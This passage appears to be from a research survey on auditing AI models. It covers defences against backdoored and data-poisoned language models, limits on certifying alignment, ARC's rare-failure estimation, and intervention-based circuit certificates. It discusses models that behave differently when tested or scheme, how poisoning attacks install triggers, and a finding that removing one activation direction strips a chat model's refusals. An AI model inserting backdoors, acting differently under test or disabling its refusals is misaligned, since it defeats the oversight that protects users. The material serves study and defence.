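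Suppose the VC dimension is 1,000 and the backdoor affects at most one input in a million. The defender draws about 200,000 random inputs, records the suspect function's outputs, and uses them to predict the output on the input being checked. The chance that the sample includes any input on which f and f* differ is at most one in five, so the prediction usually reflects the ordinary function. The defender repeats this with new samples and takes the majority prediction. If it differs from the suspect function's actual output, the input is probably the trigger. With enough repetitions, the defender wins at least 98.5 per cent of the time.

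The general prediction method takes exponential time. But if an efficient algorithm can learn the class from examples, the defender can use that algorithm instead, so every efficiently learnable class is efficiently defendable.

### Defending without learning

Defence can be much faster than learning. For decision trees whose inputs are random bit strings, the defender only has to check the depth of the leaf that the input reaches.

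Take trees with 1,000 leaves and a backdoor that affects at most one input in a trillion. A leaf at depth 20 receives about one random input in a million, so fewer than one in a thousand random inputs reach depth 20. The trigger is a random input, so in the original tree it almost certainly reaches a leaf after at most 19 tests.

Now suppose the trigger ends after b tests in the backdoored tree. Any input that matches the trigger on every bit tested along its paths through the two trees reaches the same two leaves, so the trees disagree on that input too. At least one input in 2^(19+b) matches in this way. For this fraction to be at most one in a trillion, or about one in 2⁴⁰, b has to be at least 21. The defender can therefore flag every input that ends at depth 20 or deeper.

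Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it examines how the function computes its output on the given input, without running it on any other. It is the closest thing in their theory to what interpretability researchers try to do. They have few other examples of such defences, and one obvious extension, checking each gate of a logical formula separately for unusual activity, fails. A formula can make an exception for a single input even though each gate, taken separately, receives only common patterns.

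Christiano and colleagues prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing if the attacker may choose any logical circuit of reasonable size. They leave open whether shallow circuits, whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, can be defended.

### Learning a poisoned rule back

Many attackers can't choose the function the model computes. Someone who slips examples into a training set, for instance, influences the model only through what it learns from them. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that this limits what the attacker can hide.

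Let V be the trigger rule, with V(x) = 1 if x is a trigger and 0 otherwise. Kaneko considers attacks in which V affects training only through labels. The attacker must draw inputs from the distribution on which the backdoor is later supposed to work, and pair each trigger with the malicious response and every other input with a normal one. Nothing else in training may depend on V, including the starting weights and the random choices.

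The proof is short:

1. The attacker trains a model on m examples labelled by V.
2. If the attack succeeds, the model gives the malicious response to most new triggers and to few other inputs. Whether it gives that response is therefore a good prediction of V on inputs it has never seen.
3. So the training procedure is itself an algorithm that learns V from m labelled examples.
4. A defender who has m labelled examples from the same distribution can run the same procedure and obtain a predictor with the same guarantee.

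If the attacker's model misses a share ε₁ of triggers and misfires on a share ε₀ of other inputs, the defender's predictor is wrong with probability

ε₁ Pr[V = 1] + ε₀ Pr[V = 0],

which is never more than the larger of the two error rates. It follows that any rule an attacker can install in this way can be learned back from as many examples, and that no efficient attacker can install a rule that is too hard to learn. A secret key doesn't help. If the key is in the prompt, the defender can read it, and if it is in the weights, it got there through the labels.

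The argument follows almost immediately from the definition, so how widely it applies depends on how many real attacks meet that definition. Kaneko argues that most published backdoors for language models meet it. Attacks that edit weights directly, tamper with the randomness of training or optimise the poisoned inputs against a secret do not.

### Tests on four language models

Kaneko tested the result on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. An easy rule made a list a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. A hard rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights. The attacker fine-tuned each model to give a fixed hostile reply to triggers, and the defender fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same base model to classify lists as triggers or non-triggers. The table shows accuracy on new lists after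 training with 10,000 triggers (guessing would give 50 per cent).

| Model | Easy rule: attacker | Easy rule: defender | Hard rule: attacker | Hard rule: defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91% | 91% | 51% | 48% |
| Llama-3-8B | 89% | 86% | 50% | 51% |
| Mistral-7B | 86% | 85% | 50% | 51% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94% | 93% | 51% | 50% |

With the easy rule, both sides started near chance at 10 triggers and improved together. With the hard rule, the attacker's models got 82 to 87 per cent of their training examples right but did not generalize to new lists. Lists of 16 numbers are too short for real cryptographic security, so this result shows only what ordinary fine-tuning fails to learn. It is still informative because poisoning attacks rely on ordinary fine-tuning.

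In another test, a prompt was a trigger only if it contained every phrase on a fixed list of up to ten. The attacker and the defender needed about the same number of examples to get within 5 per cent error. The numbers of examples tested rose roughly threefold at each step, and the two never differed by more than one step. The defender also nearly matched three published attacks, whose triggers are a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words. These attacks evade particular detectors, but with labelled examples, learning their trigger rules was no harder than installing them.

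### Where trigger examples come from

The defender in Kaneko's setting starts with labelled examples of the trigger, which an auditor usually doesn't have. Ordinary prompts, all labelled "not a trigger", show only that triggers are rare. An auditor who does have trigger examples already knows that the model has a backdoor, so reconstructing the trigger rule helps to block new triggers but not to discover the backdoor.

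Kaneko tried to get around this with an existing method that searches a model for likely triggers. The method supplied good enough examples when the rule involved up to eight phrases, though the defender often needed more examples, and it mostly failed with ten phrases. Kaneko also gave the search the malicious reply to look for, which an auditor who suspects an unknown behaviour wouldn't have.

Another approach relies on models memorising some of their training data. A scanner from Microsoft looks for poisoned examples in the text a model produces and reconstructs triggers from recurring phrases. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner found a working trigger in most of six models trained to write insecure code, but it has no formal guarantee and may miss triggers that depend on context. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs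 via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the premise on a model with a trigger related to Harry Potter. Only one of 512 unprompted texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it.

An auditor without examples can still screen inputs as they arrive, as in the game of Christiano and colleagues. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (Liu and Zou, 2026) does this with black-box access by asking a text classifier for a short reason along with each label. When a trigger has forced the label, the reason tends to have less to do with the text, so the method flags inputs where the reason shares unusually few words with the text. It uses 256 clean inputs to set the threshold. On two 7-billion-parameter models, the method beat every other detector tested against four standard attacks. It worked less well when the attacker also trained the model to give plausible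 reasons, and a more elaborate version made up only part of the loss.

### Which threats the theorems cover

The impossibility results apply in full to a malicious developer. A developer who controls the weights can use methods that, under cryptographic assumptions, defeat every efficient test of the finished model. Kaneko's theorem offers no protection here because the model did not learn the rule from labels. Better interpretability tools would not change this. The auditor needs evidence about how the weights were produced, for example from someone independent who supervised the training.

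The case is more hopeful when an outsider has poisoned an honest developer's training data. If the outsider tampered only through labels, cryptography can't make the trigger rule harder to learn than it was to install. The remaining difficulty is finding trigger examples. The developer has an advantage over an outside auditor here because the poisoned examples are in the training set, although they are unmarked.

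When a model's objectives arose in ordinary training, there is no attacker, and none of these theorems applies directly. Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for a model that behaves well whenever it detects signs of training. They acknowledge that the analogy is imperfect because the backdoor's trigger is random, while nothing forces such a model to misbehave on randomly chosen inputs. They also distrust defences that learn a fresh copy of the model, because a similar learning process produced the unwanted behaviour. Kaneko's proof doesn't apply either, because nobody labelled the training data according to when the model should misbehave.

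The hardness results are equally hard to apply to audits. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the cryptographic structure that their proof uses, although a trained network may be hard to interpret for less formal reasons. An auditor may also have the training data and a record of the training process, which the defender in their game lacks. Christiano and colleagues see most promise in mechanistic defences, which might identify the computation a model uses to detect that it is no longer in training. Such a defence would not depend on whether the developer inserted that computation or training produced it.

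## Proving that a model is aligned on every input

Even without a secret trigger, an honest developer's model may misbehave on prompts that nobody thought to try, so an audit can miss the behaviour. A proof that the model is aligned on every possible input would rule this out. Several theorems limit who can obtain such a proof and with what resources.

### What clean tests establish

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or word fragments), there are about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token prompts. A machine that had tried a billion prompts a second since the Big Bang would have covered about 4 × 10²⁶.

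Random tests can still give an upper bound on how often a model fails. If it fails on a share p of prompts, the chance that n random tests find no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a million tests and a failure rate of three in a million, that chance is about 5 per cent. A million tests without a failure therefore show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is no higher than about three in a million. This bound does not depend on the number of possible prompts.

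Tests can easily miss a rarer trigger. If it appears in one prompt in 100 million, a million tests have a 99 per cent chance of missing it. If the model then answers a billion prompts a day, it will misbehave about ten times a day. The limit also holds only for prompts that resemble the test prompts. It doesn't cover a user who types the trigger on purpose, or a model that behaves differently when it detects a test.

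### Rice's theorem

To cover every input without trying each one, an auditor has to reason about how the model works. Rice's theorem, from 1953, shows that no general method of doing this works for all computer programs. If a property depends only on what a program outputs for each input, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no method can correctly decide for every program whether that program has it.

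Suppose someone had a checker that could tell whether any given program ever prints a harmful sentence. For any program P that prints nothing, we could write a second program that runs P and then prints a harmful sentence. The second program prints that sentence exactly when P finishes. The checker could therefore be used to determine whether P finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do that for all programs.

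The theorem doesn't apply to the language models that companies deploy. These accept prompts of limited length, store numbers with limited precision and stop after a limited number of steps, so an auditor with unlimited time could run every prompt and find out whether the model is aligned on all of them. An agent that runs indefinitely and can save unlimited notes is closer to the programs in the theorem, but the question is still decidable if the auditor asks only about the agent's first million steps.

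Even for unrestricted programs, the theorem rules out only a method that works for all of them. People can still prove things about a particular program, such as that it sorts every list correctly. The theorem also doesn't cover properties of a program's internals, such as whether a network contains a neuron that responds to signs of testing.

### The cost of checking a network

For a network with bounded inputs, the obstacle is cost. Suppose the inputs a and b are each 0 or 1, and an output of 0 would be harmful. The network has one hidden neuron for each clause of a logical formula, and each neuron outputs 1 if its clause is false and 0 if it is true:

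- "a or b": max(0, 1 − a − b);
- "a or not b": max(0, b − a);
- "not a or b": max(0, a − b).

The output is the sum of the three, which is the number of false clauses. On the input (1, 1) every clause is true and the output is 0, so the network is unsafe. Adding a neuron for "not a or not b", max(0, a + b − 1), makes it safe, because every input then makes exactly one clause false.

Such a network is safe exactly when no input makes the whole formula true. With hundreds of inputs and three variables per clause, any fast way to certify these networks would also solve SAT quickly. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that finding an input that violates a simple requirement of this kind is NP-complete for networks whose inputs can be any numbers in a bounded range. Confirming that no such input exists is therefore coNP-complete. Finding a small circuit that matches a network on every input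 is even harder.

This is another worst-case result, and verifiers can handle some fairly large image networks. For alignment, stating the requirement formally may be a bigger problem. An auditor can easily write "the output is never 0" as a formula, but nobody knows how to do the same for "the model does not deceive its users".

### Sound, complete and fast

In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) combines these results with an argument about testing to show that no procedure for certifying alignment can be sound, complete and fast, although a procedure can have any two of these properties. A sound procedure never certifies a misaligned model, a complete one never rejects an aligned model, and a fast one finishes in polynomial time.

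| Kept | Example | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Sound and complete | An exact solver that works through every case | Can take exponential time |
| Sound and fast | Quick bounds on the output over a limited region | Leaves some aligned models without a certificate |
| Complete and fast | Certifying every model | Certifies misaligned models too |

Agarwal derives the trilemma from two theorems. The first is that a sound and complete procedure can't be fast. The proof uses Rice's theorem for models that can run any program, and the result of Katz and colleagues for ordinary networks, which Agarwal acknowledges include deployed language models. The theorem holds for requirements like "the output is never 0", provided that P and NP differ. But Agarwal states it for every alignment property that some models have and others lack. This is too broad, because whether a model answers one particular prompt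 safely is such a property, and it can be checked by running the model once on that prompt.

According to the second theorem, a sound and fast procedure can't be complete, because it can examine only a limited number of inputs. In Agarwal's example, a model with a single weight θ takes a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if x is greater than θ. The model counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Models with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 give the same output except when x lies between those two values, so only a test in that range can distinguish them.

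An auditor with the weights can read θ and compare it with 0.05. The proof assumes that two models with the same test results must receive the same verdict, which holds only for a black-box auditor. Even a black-box auditor could distinguish these two models by testing x = 0.05. Agarwal's bound on how many aligned models the auditor must reject avoids this problem because the standard for alignment is chosen after the auditor has chosen the tests.

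The trilemma still holds despite these objections because it depends only on the first theorem. If a sound and complete procedure can't be fast, then no procedure can be sound, complete and fast. But this means the trilemma restates the hardness of verification rather than combining two independent barriers. Agarwal argues that the barrier from testing would remain even if P equalled NP. It would not remain for an auditor with the weights, because an exact check of a simple requirement on bounded inputs would then be fast.

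Agarwal also trained a network with two inputs and 32 hidden neurons to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a square. A sound and fast verifier certified the requirement for a smaller square covering 49 per cent of the area, but could not certify one covering 64 per cent. This verifier is fast because it tracks only the range of each neuron's possible values, but the ranges it computes can be too wide. For example, if x lies between 0 and 1, it computes a range of −1 to 1 for x − x, which is always 0. An exact check would have been easy here, because the 32 neurons divide the square into at most 529 pieces on which the output is linear, and checking the corners of each piece is enough. The experiment therefore shows a weakness of this verifier but does not establish a limit on all fast verifiers.

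### The Alignment Trap

Yao (2025) makes the much stronger claim in *The Alignment Trap* that perfect safety through machine learning is logically impossible. People use machine learning because they can't write down every rule of good behaviour. Yao argues that a model can learn those rules only from examples that cover all of them, and that producing those examples would require a complete list of the rules. The argument depends on this premise about examples, which is doubtful. Networks learn to recognise cats although nobody derived the training pictures from a complete definition of a cat. They also make mistakes, so the argument gives some reason to expect imperfect safety, but that is a much weaker conclusion than logical impossibility.

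Yao adds five mathematical arguments, and the one about verification is the most solid. It turns a logical formula with m variables into a model that behaves safely on an input exactly when that input makes the formula true. Certifying the model then means showing that the formula is always true, which is coNP-complete. If the formula is ever false, it is false on at least one of the 2ᵐ inputs, which is an error rate of at least 2⁻ᵐ, so the proof applies to any auditor who tolerates only error rates below 2⁻ᵐ.

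Yao expects society to demand error rates of one in a billion from powerful systems. Greater complexity moves that standard out of the hard range, whereas Yao places it inside the range for any sufficiently complex system. With 30 or more variables, 2⁻ᵐ is less than one in a billion, so the proof doesn't cover the standard. An auditor who ran about three billion random tests and found no errors could then say with 95 per cent confidence that the system meets it. With fewer than 30 variables, the auditor can try every input, since there are at most 540 million. With 300 variables, the proof covers error rates below 10⁻⁹⁰, and no system will ever make enough decisions for such a rate to matter if its inputs arrive at random.

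The conclusion therefore depends on two other premises. One is that the tolerated error rate shrinks towards zero as systems become more capable. Yao points out that a system making a thousand decisions a second, with one catastrophic error per billion decisions, would cause a catastrophe about every 12 days. The other is that only a guarantee for every input counts as safety. Yao defends this by arguing that a capable system may search for the rare situations in which it can misbehave, so nobody should treat its inputs as random. That is a good reason to distrust failure rates from random tests, but it doesn't show that such a system is as hard to certify as the models in the proof, which encode arbitrary formulas.

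Another of the five arguments, that safe models take up zero volume among all possible settings of the weights, contains an error. Yao gives each model a safety margin that changes continuously with the weights, and calls the model safe if its margin is at least ε. But if one model has a margin of 2ε, then all models with close enough weights also have margins above ε, and these models fill a region with positive volume. Yao's arguments that training can't reach a safe model, and that no finite amount of data can teach one, rely on the zero-volume claim or a stronger one.

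### Rejecting some safe models

People who certify software face the same trilemma, and they usually give up completeness. A type checker, which looks for mistakes such as adding a number to a word, rejects some programs that would have run without error, and programmers rewrite their code until it passes. A developer could likewise release only models that pass a sound check, and redesign or retrain the rest.

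This is practical only if useful models can pass, so it helps to build them with the check in mind. Ladner and Althoff's retrained autoencoder had a much lower certified error, which shows that training can make a network easier to verify.

A developer can also place the guarantee outside the network. Suppose a model manages payments, and a short program between the model and the bank blocks every transfer above $100. Anyone who reads the program can prove that no single transfer will exceed the limit, whatever the model does. But nobody can write a short program that blocks dishonest advice.

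### Shorter proofs from known mechanisms

If researchers understand how a network works, they may be able to prove facts about its behavior without checking every input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on 151 small transformers trained to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, few enough to run them all and compare the results with what was proved.

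The transformers give more attention to larger numbers, about 3.4 times as much for each increase of 1, and copy the number that gets the most. Gross and colleagues used this simple mechanism to write 102 proof strategies, each of which calculates a guaranteed minimum for a model's accuracy.

One strategy checks only inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. The model's output depends on a weighted average over the four positions, so the worst case is always one in which the number that pushes the output furthest toward a wrong answer fills all the remaining positions. If the model is correct on these simplified inputs, it is also correct on the inputs they represent.

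| Proof strategy | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Check the simplified inputs | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Also use the attention mechanism to group cases | 70.2% | 2 million |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding up bounds | 34.9% | 2 million |
| Approximate a minor pathway, with a crude bound on the error | 0.0003% | 2 million |

The figures are averages over the 151 models. Knowledge of the mechanism cut the computation needed for the proof by a factor of about four million and weakened the guarantee by less than five percentage points. The proofs that needed the least computation gave much weaker guarantees, because they relied on worst-case assumptions about everything they left unexplained. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was tighter for models that matched the simplified description more closely, so the guarantee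 can be used to measure how faithful an explanation is.

Gross and colleagues identify the build-up of small errors as the main obstacle. If ten parts of a network each add an unexplained error of up to 1, unrelated errors typically add up to about 3, but a proof has to allow for 10. In these models, approximating several weight matrices separately made the worst-case error orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which left the guarantee useless. They suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why such errors don't build up.

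Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025) continued this line of work. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes it as a way to assess explanations from any source, since a better explanation should yield a tighter guarantee from a shorter proof.

The method was tested only on small models, with one layer and no perceptrons. It also guarantees only average accuracy, which is a weakness for an audit because even the 95.3 per cent figure allows errors on nearly 800,000 inputs, more than enough to hide a trigger. Finally, the method requires a task with a known right answer, which limits the behaviour an audit could use it to check.

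### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case assumptions about the unexplained parts with estimates of what typically happens. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, is trying to use such estimates to calculate how often a model will fail, even if no one has seen it fail yet. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Few prompts would trigger the failure today, but most might in 2032.

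The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates the potential gain. Suppose a model causes a catastrophe only if three independent conditions hold at once, and each holds in one case in a million. All three then hold in one case in 10¹⁸. Estimating that rate by looking for cases where all three hold would take about 10¹⁸ samples, but estimating the rate of each condition separately would take about three million in total.

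The estimate depends on the three conditions being independent. If a single trigger sets off all three, catastrophes could occur in one case in a million, a trillion times more often than estimated. An auditor would need evidence from the model's internals that the conditions have no common cause.

ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if it never relies on the assumption that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose a mechanistic method starts with a default estimate of 0 for a network's average output, then runs the network on 100 of its 2ⁿ inputs and gets 1 each time. Its new estimate is 100/2ⁿ, because the runs show the output for only those 100 inputs. Ordinary sampling would give an estimate of 1. The mechanistic estimate suits an auditor whose model may be behaving well only on the tests, though it looks perverse for most purposes.

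*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents such a method for multi-layer perceptrons with random weights. The method describes a layer's activations by a few statistics, such as averages, variances and correlations between neurons, and uses the weights to calculate the same statistics for the next layer. For example, if a neuron's total input z follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a formula gives the average of max(0, z) as about 0.4 without sampling.

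Wu and colleagues prove that, for wide networks of fixed depth, their method can reach high accuracy with less computation than sampling, by a factor that grows in proportion to the width. The proof covers polynomial activation functions. In tests on ordinary perceptrons with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method was in some cases over 100 times more efficient, and its advantage grew as the event became rarer.

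Trained networks are harder to analyze than random ones because training can create structure that a few simple statistics don't capture. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) plans to find that structure and give it to the estimator as advice. But Mike Winer acknowledges in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) that ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type.

### Do surprising properties have short explanations?

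The Alignment Research Center's plan also assumes that the structure exists. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has argued that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. If 11 per cent of the digits of π were threes, mathematicians would expect to learn why. Eric Neyman turned this idea into a precise conjecture in the center's paper *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025).

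The conjecture concerns reversible logical circuits, which turn strings of 3n bits into strings of 3n bits and never give two inputs the same output. A circuit has the surprising property if no input that ends in n zeros produces an output that ends in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ inputs of this kind, and in a random circuit each has about one chance in 2ⁿ of producing such an output. One would therefore expect about 2ⁿ cases, and the chance of none is about

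e^(−2ⁿ).

For n = 10, one would expect about a thousand cases, and the chance of none is roughly 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵.

Some circuits have the property anyway. For example, a circuit that flips every bit has it because it turns final zeros into final ones. According to the conjecture, whenever a circuit has the property, there is a reason that a fast program can check. More exactly, there is a polynomial-time verifier that takes a circuit and a piece of advice. For every circuit with the property, some advice of polynomial length makes the verifier accept, but for 99 per cent of random circuits, no advice makes it accept.

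If the conjecture required 100 per cent instead of 99 per cent, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most theorists doubt. The weaker version allows the verifier to accept some circuits that lack the property. For example, a circuit that leaves the first n bits alone and scrambles the rest at random has about a 37 per cent chance of having the property. The verifier would probably have to accept all such circuits to avoid rejecting the ones that have the property.

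If something similar is true of trained networks, then when a model never fails in a way that chance alone would make common, there is a reason that a program, the verifier, can check quickly. An auditor could ask the developer for the reason and run the verifier without having to understand either. ARC expects such explanations to be as large as the network and just as unreadable. But the verifier's acceptance would be weaker evidence than a proof, and a malicious developer could look for a model that it wrongly accepts.

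The conjecture is also only that the advice exists, and finding it may be infeasible. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody can learn anything from its code beyond its inputs and outputs. Winer concludes that analysing finished weights would be hopeless in the worst case, so ARC wants to watch training and record structure as it forms.

One objection raised in the discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a critique by the former ARC researcher David Matolcsi, is that an explanation of limited size has to leave things out, and that a model's scheming may contribute nothing to its performance in training. A method that explains why the model performs well could therefore omit the scheming an auditor is looking for.

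So far there is little evidence for or against the conjecture. Neyman reports that small circuits with the property had a very obvious structure, as the conjecture predicts, but small circuits leave little room for an obscure structure. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) proves that, given a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself. These versions are easier for sceptics to refute, and refuting one would show that either the conjecture or the extra assumption is false. Hilton says ARC would abandon the conjecture if more than a tiny fraction of random circuits turned out to have the property, since it would then be no coincidence.

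In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, describes two separate bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he considers very likely. The second is that finding an explanation of what a network does is not much harder than training it, and he gives that less than even odds. He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its work obsolete at about 10 per cent.

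## What a limited number of interventions can certify

Auditors who can't prove anything about every input can still swap or remove activations on a sample of prompts and use the results to support a claim about the model's mechanism. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) works out which claims such experiments can establish and how many interventions that takes.

### The nearest mechanism that makes a claim false

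Suppose an auditor thinks that a few attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between words, carry a model's answer. The auditor claims that replacing those heads' activations with their activations from another prompt, which is called an interchange intervention, makes the model switch to the other prompt's answer more than 90 per cent of the time.

A certificate is a rule for deciding when to assert such a claim. Its error level α is the highest allowed probability of asserting the claim when it is false, however long the experiment runs. With α = 0.05, the data must favour the claim by about 20 to 1 before the rule asserts it.

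If the swap really works 94 per cent of the time, the hardest alternative to rule out is a mechanism in which it works exactly 90 per cent of the time. One trial raises the logarithm of the odds against that alternative by an average of

0.94 × ln(0.94/0.90) + 0.06 × ln(0.06/0.10) ≈ 0.01.

This number is the information distance D* from the actual mechanism to the nearest one that makes the claim false. When the auditor can choose between several kinds of experiment, the general definition is

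D* = max over w of min over θ′ of Σₐ wₐ KL(Pₐ ‖ P′ₐ).

Here wₐ is the share of trials that use experiment a, and θ′ ranges over the mechanisms that make the claim false. KL is the average gain per trial, calculated as above from the outcome probabilities under the actual mechanism (Pₐ) and under θ′ (P′ₐ).

He and colleagues prove that any certificate sure to assert the claim eventually needs, on average, at least

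ln(1/α) / D*

trials. With α = 0.05 and D* = 0.01, that is 3/0.01, or about 300. If D* is zero, some false alternative produces the same data as the truth, or data as close to it as one likes. A certificate then asserts the claim with a probability of at most 5 per cent, even after a billion trials.

The auditor doesn't know the actual mechanism, so they have to estimate D* from a small pilot experiment. The size of D* depends on which parts of the system the experiment reaches, how the measured quantity behaves near a threshold, and the exact claim being tested.

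### Same outputs, different wiring

Two networks of four on-off units show how D* can be zero. In the first, each unit computes whether an odd number of the other three are on, with occasional errors. In the second, the units form a chain and each copies the one before it, also with errors. The input is the starting state of the first unit, and the output is the state of one unit two updates later.

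In the first network, the output unit combines the results of the other three units, each of which has combined three starting states. The input therefore enters three times and every other starting state twice. Anything that enters twice cancels, so the output would always equal the input if there were no errors. With errors, it equals the input 57.8 per cent of the time. He and colleagues set the chain's error rate to give exactly the same figure.

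The networks differ in integrated information, a measure of how much a system loses when cut into parts. It is 0.28 bits for the first network and zero for the chain. One contested theory identifies this quantity with consciousness, but here it serves as a test case because it depends on wiring and can be calculated exactly in small networks. No number of input-output trials at that delay can distinguish the networks. Recording a single interior unit identifies the network at odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials, and recording all four units does so in about four.

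The two models can't be told apart in this specific setting, but their outputs do differ after one update or three. Two models that agree on every possible input would be equally safe to use as long as neither is updated. The result matters to an auditor whose tests cover only some inputs. A model might refuse a request because it detects the harm or because it detects the test. If both mechanisms give the same answers to every available query, running more of those queries won't show which one caused the refusal.

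Internal access can leave the same gap. When He and colleagues left one of the four units unrecorded, the one-update data fitted any value of integrated information from 0 to 1.13 bits equally well, and the maximum was 1.21 bits. In a larger network with two hidden units, longer recordings still revealed only the product of the units' reliabilities. Setting one hidden unit by hand was enough to distinguish networks that had looked identical, so an auditor in this position gains more from permission to intervene than from longer recordings.

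### Comfortable margins and expensive evidence

A claim can be true by a wide margin and still take many trials to establish. Suppose three heads carry the answer on 90.1 per cent of prompts, and no other group of fewer than twenty heads gets above 90 per cent. The circuit size at a 90 per cent threshold is then three, so the claim "at most ten heads" is true. If the true rate for those three heads were 90.0 per cent, the size would be twenty and the claim would be false. To establish the claim, the auditor therefore has to distinguish 90.1 from 90.0 per cent, which takes at least 540,000 trials on average.

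The number of interventions needed grows with the inverse square of the gap, so halving the gap quadruples the number. The same happens with integrated information, which uses one criterion to choose how to cut the system and another to report the loss. Among 6,000 small networks whose true claims all held by a margin of at least 0.13 bits, the hardest 1 per cent to certify needed at least 880 times as many interventions as the typical network.

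He and colleagues found similar differences in six versions of GPT-2 on the two-name task. Five of them differ only in random seed. The table shows the smallest group of heads that carries the answer on more than 90 per cent of prompts, and the median number of interventions needed to certify that a group of that size exists.

| Model | Heads needed | Success rate | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
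| Original GPT-2 | 3 | 90.5% | 93,916 |
| Seed 343 | 2 | 90.5% | 72,728 |
| Seed 49 | 2 | 90.7% | 43,756 |
| Seed 777 | 2 | 95.6% | 656 |
| Seed 21 | 2 | 96.3% | 528 |
| Seed 81 | 2 | 97.5% | 391 |

All six models get at least 98.9 per cent of the sentences right. If we raise the threshold to 95 per cent, three of the seed models still need two heads and the other two need three. So similarly accurate models trained the same way can have circuits of different sizes.

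The differences between the seed models' circuits are weaker evidence of different algorithms than they seem. In four of the five models, the best pair has one head in layer 8 and one in layer 10, and heads are numbered arbitrarily within a layer. During the second half of one model's training, the circuit size at the 95 per cent threshold went from two heads to three and back, while the best pair's success rate stayed between 93.7 and 96.3 per cent. Much of the difference in size may therefore come from where the threshold is set.

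### Testing only what the claim asserts

The claim "some group of at most three heads carries the answer" is true if a single such group does. An auditor who estimates the success rate of every group collects a lot of information that isn't needed to test the claim.

He and colleagues compare two valid ways of combining evidence about many groups. The first multiplies the odds for all of them, so uncertainty about each useless group lowers the total. The second averages the odds. With 470 candidate groups, the average reaches 20 as soon as one group reaches 9,400, and the logarithm of 9,400 is only about three times that of 20. In the GPT-2 models, multiplying took between 5 and 143 times as many interventions as averaging. A standard correction for multiple tests did about as well as averaging, so the saving comes more from testing the right claim than from the new statistic.

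The candidates can come from any search, however unreliable, because the certificate counts only evidence gathered after the search has proposed a group. Earlier proposals get more weight, so the amount of testing needed depends on how early the search proposes a working group and hardly at all on how many groups exist. Small circuits are hard to find, so the search may fail, but even a group found by luck can be certified if it passes the auditor's tests.

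There is no such shortcut for showing that no smaller group works, because the auditor must rule out every one. Ruling out a single group usually takes few interventions, since a pair of heads that works at least 90 per cent of the time would fail twice in a row at most 1 per cent of the time. But in the language models that He and colleagues audited, ruling out all pairs took between 110,000 and 330,000 interventions. A model with 336 heads has about 6 million groups of three and 35 billion groups of five.

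### Claims registered with their price

He and colleagues tested whether auditors can predict how many interventions an audit will need. They audited seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters on choosing between two names, recalling a country's capital and answering a multiple-choice question. For each model and task, a search proposed groups of heads and a pilot run estimated their success rates. Then, before testing on fresh prompts, the team recorded its claims, at thresholds from 50 to 98 per cent, and a predicted range for the number of interventions.

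The audit covered 223 of 224 registered claims, leaving out one that would have taken too much computation. It certified 220, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each. The number of interventions fell within the predicted range for 89 per cent of the certified claims, compared with the 80 per cent the range was designed to cover. In a separate sample of prompts, every certified group again beat its threshold, although five did so by too little to rule out chance.

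The three failures fit the theory. All involved the smallest model and the 98 per cent threshold. The best groups succeeded on 98.0 to 98.1 per cent of prompts, so close to the threshold that 200,000 interventions in each case were not enough to certify them.

The certificates took about 335,000 interventions in total. The searches and pilots before them took 8 million, though each of these needed less compute because it reused stored activations. An auditor who plans only for the certificate would therefore leave out most of the work.

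The same method can test a safety mechanism. Earlier research found that removing a single direction from a chat model's activations stops it from refusing harmful requests. For the five models that refused most often, He and colleagues needed only 120 to 200 queries to certify that removing some direction makes the model refuse fewer than 10 per cent of harmful requests. The models' refusal rates, which had ranged from 65 to 91 per cent, fell to at most 1.4 per cent. Adding such a direction made the models refuse at least 94.5 per cent of harmless requests.

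He and colleagues conclude that refusals depend on one direction. This is a stronger claim than the registered one, because removing a different direction might also work. They also counted a reply as a refusal only if a stock phrase such as "I cannot" appeared near the start. A removal that made the model produce gibberish would therefore pass the test, though the results from adding a direction make that explanation less likely. In a sixth model, which refused only 6 per cent of harmful requests before the removal, the claim was already true, and it was certified just as quickly.

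### Testing a circuit that is already on the table

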